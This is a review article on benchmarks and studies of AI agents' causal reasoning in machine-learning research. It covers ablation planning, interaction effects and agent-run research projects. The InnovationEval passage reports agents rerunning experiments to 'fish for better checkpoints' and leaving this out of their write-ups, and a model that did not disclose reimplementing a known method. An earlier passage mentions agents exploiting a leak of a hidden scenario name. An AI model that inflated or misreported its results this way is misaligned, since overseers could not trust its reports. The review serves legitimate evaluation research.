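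Six scenarios use the "Antenna Trap". A working antenna emits a signal that attracts enemies, so the best design leaves the antenna unarmoured and lets storms destroy it. In most of these scenarios the agent starts with records of surviving drones only, a selection bias that makes antenna armour look useful. Seven scenarios use the "Deployment Zone Trap", in which drones at low altitude fail more often. The real cause is electromagnetic interference, which is stronger in the zones where drones fly low and does not appear in the initial data. In *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), MBZUAI, the university that led the project, compares this to William Farr's study of cholera in 1850s London. Farr thought high ground protected people, but the cause was contaminated water lower down. The last scenario adds measurement noise that varies with the weather.

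The latest results, from the July 2026 paper, cover 30 models. Claude Opus 4.5 did best with an average survival of 68.0%, just ahead of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 High at 67.8%. Random designs averaged 52%. The project website's older *Leaderboard* has 29 models, with DeepSeek V4 Pro first at 70.9%. The paper's results date from after the researchers closed a leak that had let agents read a scenario's hidden name. In the affected attempts, access to the name raised survival by an average of 18.5 points.

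The overall averages probably understate the models' causal reasoning ability. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 79.0% on the six antenna scenarios, above the winning threshold, and 69.9% on six of the deployment scenarios. It scored 31% and 27% on the other two deployment scenarios, where conditions change between the test flights and the final mission. An agent could learn from its tests that the best armour depends on the weather, but probably not that the weather was about to change. Without these two scenarios, its average is 74.4%. The calculated optima are also not strict upper limits, since Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 92.6% on one antenna scenario.

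The agents' explanations were weaker than their designs. Chen and colleagues had three language models grade each session, including the agent's short final report. In 68.4% of sessions, which they label "no engagement", the agent neither designed meaningful experiments nor identified a causal mechanism. In another 24.1%, the agent showed some activity on every criterion but earned only 7.6% of the available credit for causal reasoning. The graders agreed only moderately on causal reasoning, and some agents may have left good reasoning out of their short reports. Still, MBZUAI reports that even the five models with the best grades scored near the bottom on causal reasoning, though they scored near the top on experimental design and use of data.

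The agents' submissions are harder to dispute. In nearly 10% of the antenna sessions, the agent tried a design with little or no antenna armour and then submitted one with considerably more. Noise may partly explain this. When a design's true survival rate is 80%, the rate measured in a batch of 20 drones has a standard error of about 9 points, so a good design can easily look worse than a mediocre one. An agent that understood why a broken antenna helps would have had reason to keep the lightly armoured design after an unlucky batch. Among designs that scored 75% to 85% in testing, those from sessions with a correct causal explanation did 3.0 points better in the final mission, and the rest did 4.5 points worse.

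More reasoning did not help GPT-5.5, which averaged 66.8% at its default setting, 67.8% at a higher one and 65.4% at the highest, differences well within the noise. Removing the selection bias raised average survival from 63.8% to 72.5%, so the biased records hurt results much more than a lack of reasoning did. The paper does not include the GPT-6 models. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on Causal Discovery Bench suggests it might do better, although that benchmark has no hidden causes.

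### Planning ablations

*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tested whether language models can plan ablations. In one task, a model reads the description of a method and proposes five ablations, which the benchmark compares with those run in 83 papers. In the other, the model reads a full conference submission and proposes two missing ablations, which the benchmark compares with those reviewers asked for.

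In a later version of the paper, the best model, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the expected ablations on average. PhD students in machine learning scored higher than GPT-5.4 on ten papers from the first task (an F1 of about 0.66 versus 0.43), mainly because they proposed fewer irrelevant experiments. Models seem to have rarely lost credit for good ideas that the authors never had. Of 105 proposals by GPT-5.4 that the researchers examined, 58 matched the authors' ablations and only 7 were valuable additions.

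Models were better at proposing experiments that remove a component than experiments that modify one. This weakness matters because removal often leaves several explanations open. For example, removing a new kind of layer also makes the model smaller, so either change could explain a worse result. Replacing the layer with an ordinary one of the same size would separate the two causes. The random rewards in the dispute described earlier were a replacement of this kind.

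AblationBench measures agreement with human researchers, not whether an ablation would distinguish between rival explanations. Its results are also out of date. In TasteVal, a 2026 test of how well models choose AI experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 was more efficient than human experts.

### Whether artificial worlds understate agents

Meaningless names and imaginary crystals stop a model from recalling the answer, but they also remove information it could use in a real training project. An agent that reads training code can see which quantities feed into which. It can also rule out a loss spike as the cause of a setting fixed before the run. This information can eliminate many causal structures before the first experiment.

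This would help with one of the main weaknesses in Liu and colleagues' results. As they increased the number of variables from 6 to 18, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from leaving 4.6 unresolved to leaving 8.5, while its success on those it resolved hardly changed. An agent that could dismiss most candidates from the start might avoid much of that loss. On TraceBench, the earlier test with simulated machines, GPT-5.5 did much worse without the names and the description of the physics. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios lack the rich domain knowledge of real research.

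But familiar knowledge can also mislead a model. The Antenna Trap works partly because armour sounds protective, just as a new optimiser sounds more important than a longer warm-up. A model with a strong prior needs more evidence to overcome it, and may stop gathering evidence sooner.

Artificial worlds are also easier than training in some ways. Samples are easy to collect, and the agent in Causal Discovery Bench receives a complete list of possible causes. The SmolLM3 team had no such list, and the fault came from a shared random seed that they had no particular reason to suspect. Agents are therefore probably better at choosing between familiar causes than the benchmarks indicate, but worse at finding one that nobody had thought of.

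Researchers could measure the effect of domain knowledge by giving agents the same simulated training system with accurate names, meaningless names and misleading ones. If agents did worse with misleading names than with meaningless ones, even when they could run enough experiments to find the truth, they would be trusting their expectations over the evidence.

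## Working out the effects of several changes together

A new training recipe usually differs from the old one in several places, and whether one change helps may depend on the others. In the invented warm-up example, the new optimiser made results worse under one schedule and better under the other. Five on-off changes give 32 possible recipes, and each change can have a different effect under each of the 16 combinations of the other four. An agent can rarely run all 32 recipes, so it has to predict most of these effects from a few results.

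### Predicting every combination

*WhatWorkedBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents work out the effects of several changes together. Each task is a small program with four or six on-off options. One program, for example, cleans up a noisy photograph with optional filters. The agent reads the program and starts with two scores, one with every option off and one with every option on. It can request a limited number of further scores, then predicts the score of all 16 or 64 combinations. The researchers had already run every combination, so they could check each prediction. The 36 tasks use 30 datasets and cover eight kinds of work, including classification, forecasting and document search.

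Let z be a combination in which option i is off, and u(z) its score. The conditional effect of option i is

Δᵢ(z) = u(z with i on) − u(z)

so an option has a separate effect for each setting of the others. Four options have 32 conditional effects in total, and six have 192. The agent's table implies a predicted value for each one. If E is the average size of the errors in these predictions, and A is the average size of the true effects, then

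recovery = max(0, 1 − E/A)

A recovery of 1 means that every effect is exactly right. Someone who predicted that no option does anything would score 0.

WhatWorkedBench fixes the random seed, so a combination always gets the same score. This removes seed noise and leaves only the problem of combining effects. The benchmark grades only the predictions. Ning and colleagues describe another benchmark, petri-bench, in which an agent has to say in which direction two factors interact and is scored on both the answer and whether its experiments support it.

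### An option that helps and hurts

One of the tasks is a search engine for scientific abstracts. It scores each document by how often the words of the query occur in it. One option, binary counts, records only whether a word occurs at all. Another, called sublinear term frequency, keeps the counts but compresses the large ones. The table gives the quality of the top ten results, where 1 is a perfect ranking:

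| | Compression off | Compression on |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 0.384 | 0.629 |
| Binary counts | 0.544 | 0.544 |

Binary counts raise the score by 0.160 when compression is off and lower it by about 0.08 when compression is on. The average effect, roughly +0.04, matches neither case.

The pattern follows from the code, where compression replaces a count c with 1 + ln(c). A word that occurs 20 times gets a weight of about 4 instead of 20, while a word that occurs once keeps its weight of 1, because ln(1) is 0. Binary counts give every word present a count of 1, so compressing them changes nothing and the documents rank the same either way. Both options probably help by stopping a document from reaching the top by repeating one word. Binary counts discard all information about how often a word occurs, but compression keeps some of it, so binary counts are an improvement only over raw counts.

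Such reversals are common in the benchmark. In 24 of the 36 tasks, at least one option raised the score in some combinations and lowered it in others, by more than 5% of the task's score range in each direction. With a threshold of 10%, 16 tasks had such an option. In one photograph task, a noise-reducing filter raised the score by 0.199 in a combination that sharpened the image afterwards, and lowered it by 0.041 in one that had already blurred it. Across all tasks, 59 of the 172 options reversed by more than 5%. An option in a six-option task has 32 chances to show both signs, so these figures don't mean that most options are unpredictable.

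### The best recipe for the wrong reasons

Ning and colleagues ran simple statistical methods on the tasks, including pair-effect ridge regression, which assigns a number to each option and each pair of options and adds them up to predict a score. With eight requested measurements, it picked an exact best combination on 15 of the 22 four-option tasks. In 13 of those 15, it still misjudged at least one conditional effect by more than 10% of the score range.

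This criterion is strict, because one bad error among 32 effects is enough to fail it. On the 15 tasks where the method found the best combination, its average recovery was 0.634, so its estimates captured a fair amount about the effects. But finding the best combination is also easier than it looks, because the method sees scores for ten of the 16 combinations, eight that it requests and two that it is given. If the best one were equally likely to be any of the 16, it would be among those ten in about 14 of 22 tasks, and a method could find it by picking the highest score it had seen.

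A small artificial case from the paper shows how far apart the two kinds of success can be. There are two options, A and B:

| | Both off | Only A on | Only B on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted score | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The prediction is right about the best recipe, its score and both free measurements, but its recovery is only 0.1. Two of the four effects are correct and the other two are off by 0.9. B is useless alone and ruins A when the two are combined, but the prediction is that B is nearly as good as A and that the two clash. This mistake does no harm as long as the team ships A. If A later proves too slow and the team switches to B, it loses the entire gain.

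The best-scoring combination of changes can even include one that does nothing. *CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for measuring what each component of an AI system contributes, and tests it on a system that answers questions from Wikipedia. The researchers varied the search method, the language model, and whether to include a step that returns the answer unchanged. They ran all 18 combinations on 50 questions and had another model grade the answers from 0 to 2. The combination reported as best included the step that does nothing, but the same system without it had the same average score, 1.78. The accompanying analysis correctly found no effect for this step. An experiment loop that only keeps the highest-scoring combination would lack this analysis and could easily record the step as an improvement.

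In the same experiment, adding up effects measured one at a time gives the wrong total. With the smallest model and no search, the average grade was 0.36. Adding the best search method raised it by 1.23, and switching to the largest model instead raised it by 0.77. Both changes together should therefore give 2.36, which is above the scale's maximum of 2. The actual average was 1.78. The upper limit of the scale probably accounts for some of the shortfall, but Lukassen and colleagues also found an interaction between search and model size when they used a statistical model designed for graded scores. Their explanation is that a small model can take the answer from a retrieved document, but without one it has to rely on what it learned in training, which is less than a large model learned.

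### Agents against a Gaussian process

The agents in WhatWorkedBench were DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ning and colleagues compared their tables with those of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, fitted to the same measurements. It predicts an untested combination from the tested ones, giving more weight to those that differ from it in fewer options. It knows nothing about what the options do. These are the results with four options and eight purchases:

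| Study and model | Tables submitted | Recovery, counting failures as 0 | Recovery, submitted tables only | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, Flash | 12 of 12 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.698 |
| First study, Pro | 4 of 6 | 0.366 | 0.549 | 0.692 |
| Repeat, Flash | 6 of 6 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Repeat, Pro | 9 of 12 | 0.503 | 0.671 | 0.667 |
| Later study, Flash | 12 of 12 | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.669 |
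| Later study, Pro | 11 of 12 | 0.691 | 0.754 | 0.692 |

In the first study and its repeat, the agents mostly did worse than a method that had never seen the code. Every table they submitted came from one of two ridge-regression tools the researchers provided, so the agents chose only the measurements and the tool. In the later study, the agents could type in their own predictions, and nearly always did. Flash then beat the Gaussian process on 11 of 12 tasks. It also beat the best of three statistical methods on 10 tasks, even though the researchers chose the best method for each task after the results were known.

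Typing in their own tables may well have let the agents use what they had understood from the code, but the later study also had a different prompt and ran on a different date, and half of its tasks were new. More than a third of Flash's average gain came from a single task, the photograph of an astronaut, where it scored 0.894 and the Gaussian process 0.259. Its second-largest gain was on another photograph. Unlike a Gaussian process, an agent can read the code of two image filters and work out how one will affect the other's output, or try them on a made-up image in its sandbox.

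The advantage may not extend to larger problems. Eight tasks on detecting heartbeats and predicting links in networks had six options and 32 purchases. Flash submitted six tables on these tasks, and the Gaussian process did better on all six, with an average recovery of 0.455 against Flash's 0.303.

Failures to submit make Pro look worse than its predictions were. Including similar runs with only four purchases, Pro failed to submit a table in 9 of 36 attempts in the first study and its repeat, while Flash never failed. In four of Pro's failures, the server had repeatedly refused requests before the 30-minute limit ran out, so these failures are not evidence of how well the model infers effects. Server refusals don't explain the other five. The reason for a missing table hardly matters to someone who needs a result, but it matters for judging the model's understanding. In the later study,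 one missing table reduced a gain of 0.063 over the Gaussian process to zero.

The agents seem to have chosen their measurements adequately. The researchers fitted the same Gaussian process to measurements chosen by Flash and to measurements chosen by a formal design. Flash's were slightly better in the first study and its repeat and slightly worse in the later one, but neither difference was clear. In Causal Discovery Bench, by contrast, nearly all errors came from the design of experiments. Agents there had to remember to hold other variables fixed, but they can't forget to do so here because every measurement sets all the options.

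### Rules that the agents knew but did not use

The previous section suggested giving agents the same system with accurate names and with meaningless ones. Ning and colleagues ran a similar test on six-option tasks with 20 purchases. Some Flash agents saw the code and what each option meant, while others saw only letters. The extra information made no clear difference, raising average recovery by 0.010 in the first study and lowering it by 0.049 in the repeat.

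This looks surprising because removing names and descriptions made GPT-5.5 perform much worse on TraceBench. The submission tools are a likely reason for the difference. All of these agents submitted ridge-regression tables, which depend only on the measured scores, so what an agent learned from the code could affect only which combinations it chose to measure and which tool it picked.

A further test supports this explanation. Code often shows that an option has no effect in certain combinations. For example, the width of a filter doesn't matter when the filter is off, and compression doesn't matter with binary counts. In the photograph task, such rules reduce 64 combinations to 36 that behave differently. An agent that knows the rules can run one combination from each equivalent group and copy its score to the others.

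The researchers asked Flash to list these rules for four tasks before it bought anything, and it found all six. But its eight final tables all contradicted the rules, giving different predictions for combinations it had just identified as equivalent. The predictions typically differed by about a tenth of the score range. Making the submitted tables obey the rules, without any new measurements, raised average recovery from 0.338 to 0.507. The agents stated the causal rules correctly but did not apply them in their answers, so judging their understanding by the list of rules would have overestimated the quality of their predictions.

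Most of this problem went away when agents could submit their own numbers, and seven of the eight tables they typed obeyed every rule. In another version, four new agents received a fixed set of measurements and had to pass their rules to a statistical tool, which applied them. All four did so correctly. Their average recovery was 0.682, compared with 0.710 for typed tables based on the same measurements. With only four tasks, the two scores are effectively tied, but one advantage of having a program apply the rules is that someone can check them.

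These studies tested only DeepSeek's two models, and stronger models might have ignored the ridge tools from the start. All the programs are small enough to run on an ordinary CPU, every option is either on or off, and none of the tasks involves training a language model. The reversals therefore show what can happen when changes combine, but not how often it happens in language-model training.

### Interactions in language-model training

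In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much computing various improvements save in small models. Multiplying the individual savings together predicted that the modern recipe would need 21.7 times less computing than the LSTM, an older architecture, but the actual figure was 7.9. Crediting each change with the saving it showed separately would therefore overstate the total improvement by a factor of nearly three.

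Changes can also cancel each other out. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines ways of altering the training text when there is too little of it. Offset prediction, which changes the token the model has to predict, lowered the loss from the baseline's 4.015 to 3.890. Masking 15% of the tokens as well raised it to 4.004, removing almost all of the gain. Training on reversed text, by contrast, worked better when combined with offset prediction.

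In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to a small language model: the Muon optimiser, extra normalisation, a gate on the attention layers, layers divided into experts, and a less compute-intensive replacement for most of the attention layers. Sengupta trained the 16 of the 32 possible combinations that include an odd number of changes, each with two seeds. This fractional factorial design uses runs efficiently because every run helps to estimate every effect. The noise between seeds was 0.0036, which gives each average effect a standard error of about 0.0013. Dividing the same 32 runs equally between a baseline and five single changes would have given a standard error of 0.0022 and no information about interactions.

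Four of the changes lowered the loss on average, by between 0.019 and 0.098 nats, and these gains were mostly additive. The interactions were smaller but appeared with both seeds. For example, Muon lowered the loss by about 0.063 nats with ordinary attention and 0.038 with the replacement. Differences of this size would matter to a team comparing modest refinements.

Halving the number of runs makes some interactions impossible to tell apart. Every run has an odd number of changes switched on, so Muon and the attention replacement are both on or both off exactly when an odd number of the other three is on. Even with more seeds, an interaction between those two can't be distinguished from a three-way interaction among the other three. Sengupta therefore has to assume that interactions among three or more changes are negligible.

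On average, the attention gate barely changed the loss, raising it by 0.002. If only pairs of changes interact, Sengupta's estimates imply that the gate lowers the loss by 0.023 in its most favourable combination and raises it by 0.027 in its least favourable one. That would be a reversal like those in WhatWorkedBench, and the average would not show it. But the same estimates imply that adding the gate alone to the unmodified model raises the loss by about 0.001. When Sengupta ran that comparison with one seed, the loss fell by 0.019. The gap is nearly four standard errors, so interactions among three or more changes probably matter here, and the estimated range for the gate is unreliable.

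The recipe with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16. Sengupta points out that nobody ran the other four changes without the gate, so this result doesn't show that the gate belongs in the recipe. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) addresses a similar gap in a study of four components of a coding agent. Its researchers ran half of the combinations, then used the components' average effects to predict the best combination. It was not in the half they had run, so they added it. For the gate, two more runs would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.01.

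## How agents explain results in whole research projects

In most of the tests so far, somebody else chose the options to compare and the score to explain. An agent that runs a whole research project makes those choices itself. It also decides when it has enough evidence to drop an idea and writes the account of the results that other people will rely on.

### Gains that came from rerunning

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. An agent has to invent a new method of post-training (the training that follows a model's initial learning from text) and beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The main test used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which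 had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

Neither GPT-5.6 Sol's method nor Claude Fable 5's came close to SDPO. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, so part of that gain may have come from extra training time rather than the idea. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

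The agents' write-ups gave a better impression. When progress stalled, both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless change more chances at a lucky score. With the seed noise of 0.004 from the earlier example, the best of ten runs of one recipe will have a loss about 0.006 below the recipe's average. If the baseline has run only once, the best of ten runs with a useless change will beat it ten times out of eleven.

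Both agents' transcripts show that they recognised the reruns would inflate their scores, and Claude Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and only for some metrics, while GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Owen and Bye don't say whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. A test of causal reasoning alone would not have caught the problem, because both agents correctly identified a cause of their higher scores but neither fully reported it.

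The write-ups also barely acknowledged the existing work behind the new methods and described the methods' mechanisms in detail, although those mechanisms did little. Owen and Bye note that this was not directly untrue. But a reader who sees a detailed mechanism next to a higher score will naturally assume that the mechanism explains the score.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, but did not mention this in its write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative results. SDPO was already known to work, so the attempts more likely failed because of a fault in the implementation or the settings. The agent then presented a different change as its main innovation. An ablation would have shown that this change contributed little to the score.

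InnovationEval has so far used only one human invention as its target, so the percentages could be quite different with another invention. The gap between what the agents knew and what they wrote is more informative, because Epoch AI could check it against the transcripts.

### Rejecting ideas on weak evidence

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite problem. The agents reported results honestly but concluded too much from experiments that had failed. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked the papers' authors to review what it wrote. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate GPU budget.

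The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They had no complaint about the engineering. The agents had run hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves. The authors also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The paper that scored 1 was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The question was how to design an alarm that goes off when the model's accuracy drops on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, such as its attention to the examples it was given. It dismissed all six of its approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that internal signals offer no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed signals to this general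 claim "a huge leap".

Nguyen added that, in his experience, those particular signals don't work. So the agent was probably right about what it had tested and wrong only to generalise from it. The paper also claimed that no alarm can detect a change in how the answers depend on the inputs when the inputs themselves stay the same. This claim is sound and needs no experiments, because the alarm receives only the inputs, which look the same whether or not the answers have changed.

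By Bayes' rule, a failed experiment may be only weak evidence against an idea. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being good, and a small experiment detects a good idea 30% of the time and gives a false positive for a bad one 5% of the time. If the experiment finds nothing, the odds that the idea is good become 0.70 / 0.95, a probability of 42%. An experiment that detects good ideas 80% of the time would reduce it to 17%. An agent that drops every idea after one small negative experiment will therefore lose many good ones. Kirgis and colleagues found that their agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so dropping ideas this way pushed them towards their weakest hypotheses.

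The TabPFN agent also proposed its own alarm, which beat two published methods on artificially altered data. The agent had rewritten at least one of those methods itself, although the original code was public, so the alarm may have won partly because the agent's version was poor. The alarm's AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.76 on the altered data to 0.60 on real data.

The other paper was about whether a language model's personality can be controlled by changing its weights directly. The agent fine-tuned models on text with a particular trait, such as formality or cheerfulness, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. David Africa, one of the original authors, called this measure weak and potentially circular. A model that had only learned cheerful words would score as more cheerful. Africa also objected that the agent had compared its weight changes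 with random ones, but not with those from ordinary fine-tuning. Without that control, nobody can tell which effects come from the trait and which from fine-tuning itself. The placebo in ReplayRCA, described earlier, serves the same purpose by restarting a failed run without any correction.

The agents also made some good inferences. When one of the AI reviewers they could consult demanded stronger evidence, the personality agent compared its method with a competing one that had the same training budget. The comparison overturned the agent's main claim, and the agent reported the result. When a replication appeared to reverse the TabPFN agent's negative finding, that agent checked the statistics and found an error. Assistants working for the main agents misreported results five times, and the main agents caught every case. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or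 misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion.

They sort the agents' problems into five failure modes: poor judgement about the standard for publishable research, uncreative responses to design flaws, failure to abandon dead ends, poor awareness of resources, and drifting from instructions. The first three bear on inference from evidence because they concern what the agents did once the evidence turned out to be weak. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished TabPFN paper made essentially the same criticism as Nguyen, that a negative result on six hand-designed statistics could not rule out an advantage, but listed it among many minor points. The agents generally answered such criticism with caveats and narrower claims instead of a stronger experiment.

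The unspent budgets are more relevant to inference than the forgotten instructions, which have little to do with it. Both agents finished with over half of their $3,000 left, so a lack of money doesn't explain why their experiments were small.

Other models made similar mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol also relied on experiments that were too small when it attempted the TabPFN question, though it did find a real dataset to test on. When the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents' software after some pilot runs, it made broad changes and gave too much weight to a single result.

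Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and that their co-authors disagree about whether the underlying problem is creativity, judgement or reasoning. The agents also had to produce a paper, which may have encouraged them to turn a lack of results into a negative finding. But the specific criticisms, such as the point that six failed signals can't show that every signal fails, don't depend much on anyone's views about AI.

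Newer models still fall short of professional standards. In Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general ability, attempted real tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard that the group expects of its employees. This result covers the work as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from misreading evidence.

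### More efficient than the experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the strongest evidence in the agents' favour. The benchmark has eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single GPU and reports the numbers. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 and is instructed not to offer causal explanations or suggest next steps, so the Researcher has to do all the interpretation. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem.

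The measure is how much computing the Researcher needs to reach a given score:

compute multiplier = C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

Here s is the lower of the two final scores, and C(s) is the number of GPU-hours an attempt took to reach it. The lower-scoring attempt counts as having used its whole 40-hour budget. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours and keeps improving, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. Jaffe and Sherburn use the best expert attempt on each problem and average the multipliers over attempts and problems. They first compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the result.

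Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was very probably more efficient than the best experts on this kind of problem, though how much more is uncertain. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The formula contains only scores and GPU-hours, so TasteVal rewards good outcomes, not correct explanations. Correct explanations still help, because a Researcher that misunderstands a result will probably waste compute on the wrong follow-up. But a wrong explanation can lead to the right experiment. Suppose a Researcher filters out messy web pages, sees the loss fall and credits the removal of spam, when the cause is that the remaining pages are longer. Stricter filtering may keep helping, and the Researcher could then score well without finding out why.

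Jaffe and Sherburn could test the Researcher's explanations with little extra work, because the Coder keeps enough code and notes to reproduce every submission. They could ask the Researcher how much each part of its final recipe contributed, then remove the parts one at a time and compare its estimates with the measured effects.

Their findings on interpretation are less favourable than the multiplier. In the transcripts they reviewed, models were worse than experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure the variation between runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while people typically made one change at a time.

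Claude Fable 5.1 still had a multiplier of about 1.7, though with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81. One reason may be that noise did little harm in these problems. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments from four of the problems nine times each with new seeds. A single run differed from the experiment's true average score by about a fifth of the typical change from one experiment to the next. Most changes were therefore much larger than the noise, and an agent could usually trust a single run. This would not hold for a team choosing between small refinements.

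The same data give a rough measure of how well models predict results. Models were given the earlier experiments in an attempt and a description of the next experiment, and had to predict its score. Predicting that the last score would repeat gave an error of 0.61, in units of the typical change, and noise makes an error of at least 0.21 unavoidable. The best models closed about half of the gap between these two errors.

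More thinking between experiments may help too. In one variant, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep working while an experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment finished. It often wrote numerical predictions in advance and listed the results that would make it stop an experiment. This variant was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement.

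### Agents inside AI companies

Companies that use agents in their own research can observe them on problems that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes researchers who use coding agents all day, often several at once. The agents have become good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. This is some of the best evidence that agents can diagnose everyday faults in practice. These faults are probably easier to diagnose than the bottlenecks in OpenAI-Proof Q&A, each of which delayed a major project, and researchers can quickly see whether a fix works.

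*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up in November, gives more detail. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

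The 79% figure is the closest of these to a measure of causal attribution, but monitoring a run mostly means noticing problems. An agent can correctly report that the loss has spiked or that a machine has stopped responding without knowing why. The earlier tests with altered systems found a large gap between detecting a change and identifying it, so success at monitoring doesn't show that an agent can explain what it detects.

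For the September figures, another AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably favours work with a quick, visible result, such as a program that either runs or doesn't. A wrong explanation of a benchmark drop may go unnoticed for months. If the November figures rest on the same method, they too will be weak evidence of how well agents explain results. Success also often depended on people, who intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. OpenAI states that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

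METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The 80% figure rests on observation because nobody could run a second Anthropic without AI for comparison. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

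METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic also withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the evidence METR could use came from tasks with clear answers. The assessment is therefore weak evidence about how well agents interpret results, though it supports the view that they are useful in research.

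### Why the findings differ

| Test | Models | What the agent produced | Basis of the grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InnovationEval | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 | A new training method and a write-up | Gain compared with a human method, after manual checks | 15% of the human gain for GPT-5.6 Sol, no improvement for Claude Fable 5 |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | A research paper | Reviews by the original authors | Both papers rejected |
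| Epoch AI's own work | Six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 | Real tasks from the group's work | The standard expected of its employees | None met the standard |
| TasteVal | Twenty models, with Claude Opus 5.5 the best | A solution with a high score | Hidden test score and computing used | 2.3 times the best experts' efficiency |

Model generation probably explains some of why agents did worse in the unsuccessful projects, since efficiency on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But it doesn't seem to explain everything. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote both of the rejected papers, also took the TasteVal test as a Researcher and was roughly as efficient as the best experts, with a multiplier of 0.84 (interval 0.45 to 1.78). The same model could therefore match experts when it had a score to improve and still write papers that experts firmly rejected. Claude Fable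 5.2, which is newer than the models in InnovationEval, also fell short on Epoch AI's own work.

The human standard also differed between the studies. TasteVal's experts had the same 40 GPU-hours as the models and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The authors who reviewed the agents' papers had spent months on their questions, while the agents had six days. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, because the agents did not use what they were given.

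The most important difference is probably whether the agent has a reliable score to guide it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the score on four of their problems. The Researcher knew a hidden score existed but not how the Coder calculated it, so it had to decide what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts also never attempted this version, so it may be harder for people too. But nothing else about the problems changed, so this is the cleanest comparison available. Both models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly took them from its own training data, and those tests often predicted the real score poorly.

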